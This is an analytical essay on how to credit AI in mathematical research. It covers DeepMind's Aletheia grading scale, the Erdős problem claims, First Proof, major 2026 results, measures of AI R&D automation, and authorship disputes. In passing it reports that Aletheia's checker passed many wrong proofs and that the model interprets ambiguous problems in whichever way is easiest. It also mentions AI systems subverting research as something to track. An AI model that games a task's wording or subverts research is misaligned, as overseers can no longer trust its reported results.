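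Aletheia is a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model. One part writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, another looks for mistakes and a third revises the proof, until the checker approves it or the agent reaches a limit on attempts. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe the agent and propose grading machine-assisted results on two scales. A letter shows who produced the core mathematical content:

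- H: mainly people, with minor help from AI
- C: people and AI together, both in an essential way
- A: AI, without any essential human intervention ("essentially autonomous").

A number shows how significant the result is, whoever produced it.

| Level | Significance | The team's own results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty, like a competition problem or a doctoral exercise | Three Erdős problems (A0) |
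| 1 | New, but too slight for a professional research paper | Erdős problem 1051 (A1) |
| 2 | Publishable in a journal in good standing | Eigenweights (A2), two C2 papers and two H2 papers |
| 3 | A major advance, worthy of the top five journals | None |
| 4 | A landmark, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | None |

Rating a result's importance separately from the human contribution is clearly better than giving a single grade, because a company can't then make a trivial result look important by pointing out that no human helped.

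The paper on eigenweights is a good test of the letters. Eigenweights are constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry. Tony Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang had calculated some of them but did not know how to find them all. DeepMind had included one of the solved cases in an internal benchmark. When a model eventually solved it, the three mathematicians preferred its solution to their own, which encouraged the team to give Aletheia the general problem. People asked for the eigenweights of three families of groups, one family at a time, and Aletheia solved each correctly with techniques from a field that the three mathematicians did not know well. Feng then wrote the paper.

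Feng and colleagues grade this result A because the human contribution lay only in the exposition, "aside from posing the original questions". That exception covers both steps of problem formulation, which are deciding what the paper should be about and stating the problem precisely. Asking these questions also took considerable expertise, since they arose from a theory that Feng, Yun and Zhang had developed. A paper can therefore be graded "essentially autonomous" even though people formulated the problem. The grade follows the published definition, but many readers will take the phrase to mean that the machine did all the research. A third mark showing who posed the question would prevent this misreading.

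The letters can also understate the machine's part. If a conversation with an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea, but the AI states no mathematics of its own, the result counts as H, even if the research would not have happened without the conversation.

### The Erdős claims of October 2025

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Britain, launched a website in 2023 to collect them and record which ones are solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote in a social media post, which he later deleted, that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. The site listed the problems as open only because he did not know of any solution, and GPT-5 had found papers that already solved them.

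*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains that "open" on the site roughly means only that at least one mathematician has searched online for a published solution without finding one. GPT-5 was useful because it found papers that were evidently hard to find, but the people who wrote them had already solved the problems, in some cases decades earlier.

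### From 700 open problems to four new answers

DeepMind's team had Aletheia try every problem that Bloom's site listed as open in early December 2025. Their report is unusually informative because it includes the failures.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Solutions that Aletheia's checker thought might be correct | 212 |
| Solutions that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
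| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős intended | 13 |
| New, as far as anyone can tell | 4 |

People could not grade 12 of the 212 solutions, in some cases because the question was too open-ended. Of the remaining 200, 137 were fundamentally wrong, although Aletheia's checker had passed them. Another 50 were correct but pointless because they answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often one that made it trivial. Feng and colleagues observe that the model tends to interpret ambiguous questions in whichever way is easiest to answer.

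In five of the other 13 cases, Aletheia had found a published solution. In four more, it had worked out a solution that people later found in the literature. The remaining four results were new: two settled a whole problem (numbers 652 and 1051), and two settled one part of a multi-part problem (654 and 1040). The experts thought none of the four was substantial enough for a research paper, although 1051 later led to one.

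The number of new results fell as the checking went on. Feng and colleagues counted nine at one stage, five in the version they released in January, and four by March, after they reclassified problem 935 as a rediscovery. They call even four an upper bound. Their examples show how easily an old solution can be missed. Two mathematicians had answered problem 1089 in a passing remark in 1981, apparently without realising it. Problem 397 was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 exam to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

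Aletheia may have learned such solutions during training without keeping a record of their sources, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They found no signs of copying in the agent's reasoning, but this does not rule out the possibility.

The study also shows how much work people still did. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, cut the 212 solutions to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined in detail. The slowest step was finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement is what Erdős meant or that nobody has proved it before.

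Four out of 700 is badly out of date as a measure of ability. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes the model's construction, which came from algebraic number theory. It is still necessary to check what a solution proves and whether it is new.

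### Registers, interaction cards and sealed questions

The mathematician Terence Tao responded to the attention that followed the October claims by setting up a public wiki that records what AI has contributed to each Erdős problem. The wiki separates work by AI alone from collaboration with people. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 57 problems in the first category and 116 in the second, using data up to the end of June. The counts cover reported activity, so they do not mean that AI had fully solved 173 problems.

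The entry for problem 728 shows how hard it can be to fill in such a record. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously, with no earlier solution in the literature. The website's statement was vague, so people had to decide what Erdős had meant. For a while, some of them believed that the AI had relied on a human's observation, which would have disqualified it. Tao helped settle the matter by vouching that it had not. Nobody guided the AI through the proof, but Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for the result, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work, so its main ideas seem to have come from people.

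Feng and colleagues propose a "human-AI interaction card", a short table of who did what, in order, with a link to the full prompts and answers. The card for the paper that grew out of problem 1051 records these steps:

1. People gave Aletheia the problem, and it solved it.
2. People stated and proved a more general version, then asked for a "meaningful, interesting generalization".
3. Gemini Deep Think proposed a broader statement, with reasons that fell short of a proof.
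4. People extended the statement again, proved it, and found examples showing that they could not improve it further.

In the third step, the model helped formulate a problem, which is rare in these records. A single letter C for the whole paper would hide this. The cards still depend on the honesty of the people who write them, and they describe only projects that succeeded. The eigenweights paper came out of a wider trial in which the agent made no progress on most problems.

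First Proof was an attempt to rule out previously published solutions and hidden human help. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians, none of whom worked for an AI company, published ten questions from their own research. They had already solved all ten but had not posted the answers online. UNU's *Mathematicians Create New AI Math Test With Unpublished Problems* explains that they put encrypted solutions on a website and released the key eight days later.

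Aletheia received the questions exactly as published, and DeepMind ran it twice with different versions of the underlying model. Most of the experts consulted judged four answers correct in one run and five in the other. Together, the two runs solved six of the ten problems, though two of the seven experts on problem 8 disagreed. That total includes a small human contribution, because experts picked the better answer to each question afterwards. OpenAI announced six likely solutions from an internal model, and five held up, but it had given the model some human guidance and did not disclose the details.

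Sealing the answers worked fairly well, although a sketch of one solution turned out to be online. But the test covers only the last stage of research, proving a statement that someone has already made precise. The organisers acknowledge that choosing questions and developing theories are harder to test.

### Four results from autumn 2026

By the autumn, the disputes were no longer mainly about minor Erdős problems. Four results show how the human contribution can vary even when the mathematics is excellent.

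The first concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every method needs time that grows exponentially with n. Anthropic refuted it in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. OpenAI published a separate refutation with a proof in Lean. Researchers found simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

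In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the work.

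Google DeepMind's 2 December result proves one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about class groups. Class groups measure how far a number system departs from unique factorisation into primes. Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Pagano had also worked on Aletheia.

Two days later, OpenAI released six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere under continuous changes but not under smooth ones. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean.

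| Result | Who posed the problem | Who guided the search | Who or what checked it | Who simplified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT algorithm (Anthropic) | People | Nobody, for the core algorithm | Lean, for OpenAI's separate refutation | Other researchers, within days |
| Minimum spanning trees | People | Almost nobody, by the researchers' account | The three researchers | The three researchers |
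| A case of Cohen–Lenstra (DeepMind) | People | Pagano | A computer, for the main theorems | Not yet clear |
| Four-dimensional Poincaré (OpenAI) | People | Not yet clear | Lean, for the main result | Not yet clear |

The first column is the same for all four problems. They were well known, and people had stated them precisely enough that everyone could recognise an answer. The human guidance varied much more. On DeepMind's scale, the results on 3-SAT and spanning trees would get an A, while the Cohen–Lenstra result looks more like a C. The grade for the Poincaré papers depends on how much help the model had.

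Specialists would have to assign the significance levels, but the 3-SAT and Poincaré results are strong candidates for level 4. In March, Feng and colleagues wrote that no autonomous result had come close to level 3. The scale still works well for results far beyond those its designers had in mind.

The table leaves out how many problems each company tried and which ones its staff thought worth trying. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports some of OpenAI's figures for a larger release, in which an internal model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families of results. That is roughly one family for every 11 problems, a much higher rate than Aletheia's on the Erdős list, though the two sets of problems may differ in difficulty. About half the manuscripts were unverified at release, which left much of the checking to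 others.

A broader count doesn't depend on which problems the companies chose. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and machines had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

In the same analysis, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems and a quarter of the human results over the past decade. This seems to contradict the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which may take more searching than insight.

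The ranking sensibly identifies problems that matter to mathematicians, and it is hard to manipulate afterwards. But it cannot detect a machine that poses good new questions, because nobody has had time to mention them. Attention to AI results is similarly biased towards ready-made lists. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted papers, 14 of 50 selected open-problem records concern questions from Erdős.

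### How much of AI research is automated

People and machines share thousands of small tasks in AI research, so nobody could write an interaction card for a whole company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) instead proposes 14 measures for companies, governments and outside organisations to track. Several relate directly to the human share of the work.

| Measure | What a change might mean | What else could cause it |
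|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | They have moved from writing code to checking it | A new project with different needs |
| Number of researchers | Machines are replacing or supplementing staff | Hiring limits or a change in strategy |
| How the company divides its computing power | AI agents are doing more of the research | Cheaper chips or larger experiments |
| Share of spending that goes on capital | Computers are replacing labour | A rise in the price of chips |
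| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | People are handing over judgement as well as routine work | A broader definition of "high-stakes" |
| What AI systems have permission to do | Agents need less approval | Permissions that the agents seldom use |

A laboratory that spends $300 million on computing and $100 million on staff has a capital share of 75%. If the price of chips doubles and nothing else changes, the share rises to 86%, although the machines do no more of the research than before. Chan and colleagues accept that no single measure tracks automation perfectly and recommend using the measures together. For instance, they would worry if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while people were finding more defects in its work.

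Other measures on the list include tests of research ability, controlled comparisons of people working with and without AI, staff surveys, and incidents in which an AI system subverts the research process. Some of these measures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report them confidentially to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

They also point out that existing benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and measure little of how researchers generate ideas and choose between them. OpenAI collected some of this missing information when it asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind its recent models. If companies repeated this every few months, with the same questions and a larger group, they could see whether machines were beginning to set the direction of research or only carrying it out faster.

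### Who signs the paper

By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some AI contribution, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). Mathematicians and companies disagree about who should be named on these papers. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

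Feng and colleagues had people write all their final papers, even the one whose mathematics came entirely from Aletheia. They argue that an author is accountable for everything in a paper, including whether it properly credits earlier work, and that only humans can be accountable in this way. This is a good reason for a human to sign the paper, but not a reason to credit that human with the proof. A journal could name the people who answer for a paper and state separately who or what produced each part, as film credits do.

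OpenAI's practice has the opposite problem. A company's name on a paper makes it clear that no individual is claiming the mathematics, and the company can correct or withdraw the paper. However, if nobody has checked a manuscript, it is not obvious who is accountable for its contents. This was a real difficulty because about half of the 722 manuscripts were unverified.

A company may play down human help to make its model look better. Feng and colleagues say mathematicians also have an incentive to exaggerate the AI's part, because doing so brings a paper more publicity. A paper may therefore misstate who did what even when its authors are human.

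### Whether solving famous problems is the right goal

Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raised a more basic objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They see solving a problem as only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

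The history of mathematics supports this argument to some extent. Mathematicians valued the long effort to prove Fermat's Last Theorem largely for the theories it produced, and few of them needed the theorem itself. A correct but unreadable machine proof in 1900 might have removed a reason to develop those theories. A company that wants publicity also has little reason to spend months explaining a proof once a computer has checked it.

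Some answers matter even before anyone understands them well. Researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, and those arguments lost their support as soon as the hypothesis was refuted. A machine's proof can also be a starting point for understanding. Khanna, Putterman and Song simplified the spanning-tree method before publishing it, and other researchers simplified the refutation of the hypothesis within days.

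The medallists' objection is therefore strongest where nobody does this further work. Researchers could measure how often people do it by checking, a year later, how many machine-made proofs have been simplified, taught or used to prove something else. That would be a fairer test than whether a machine's first draft is readable, since human first drafts often aren't either.
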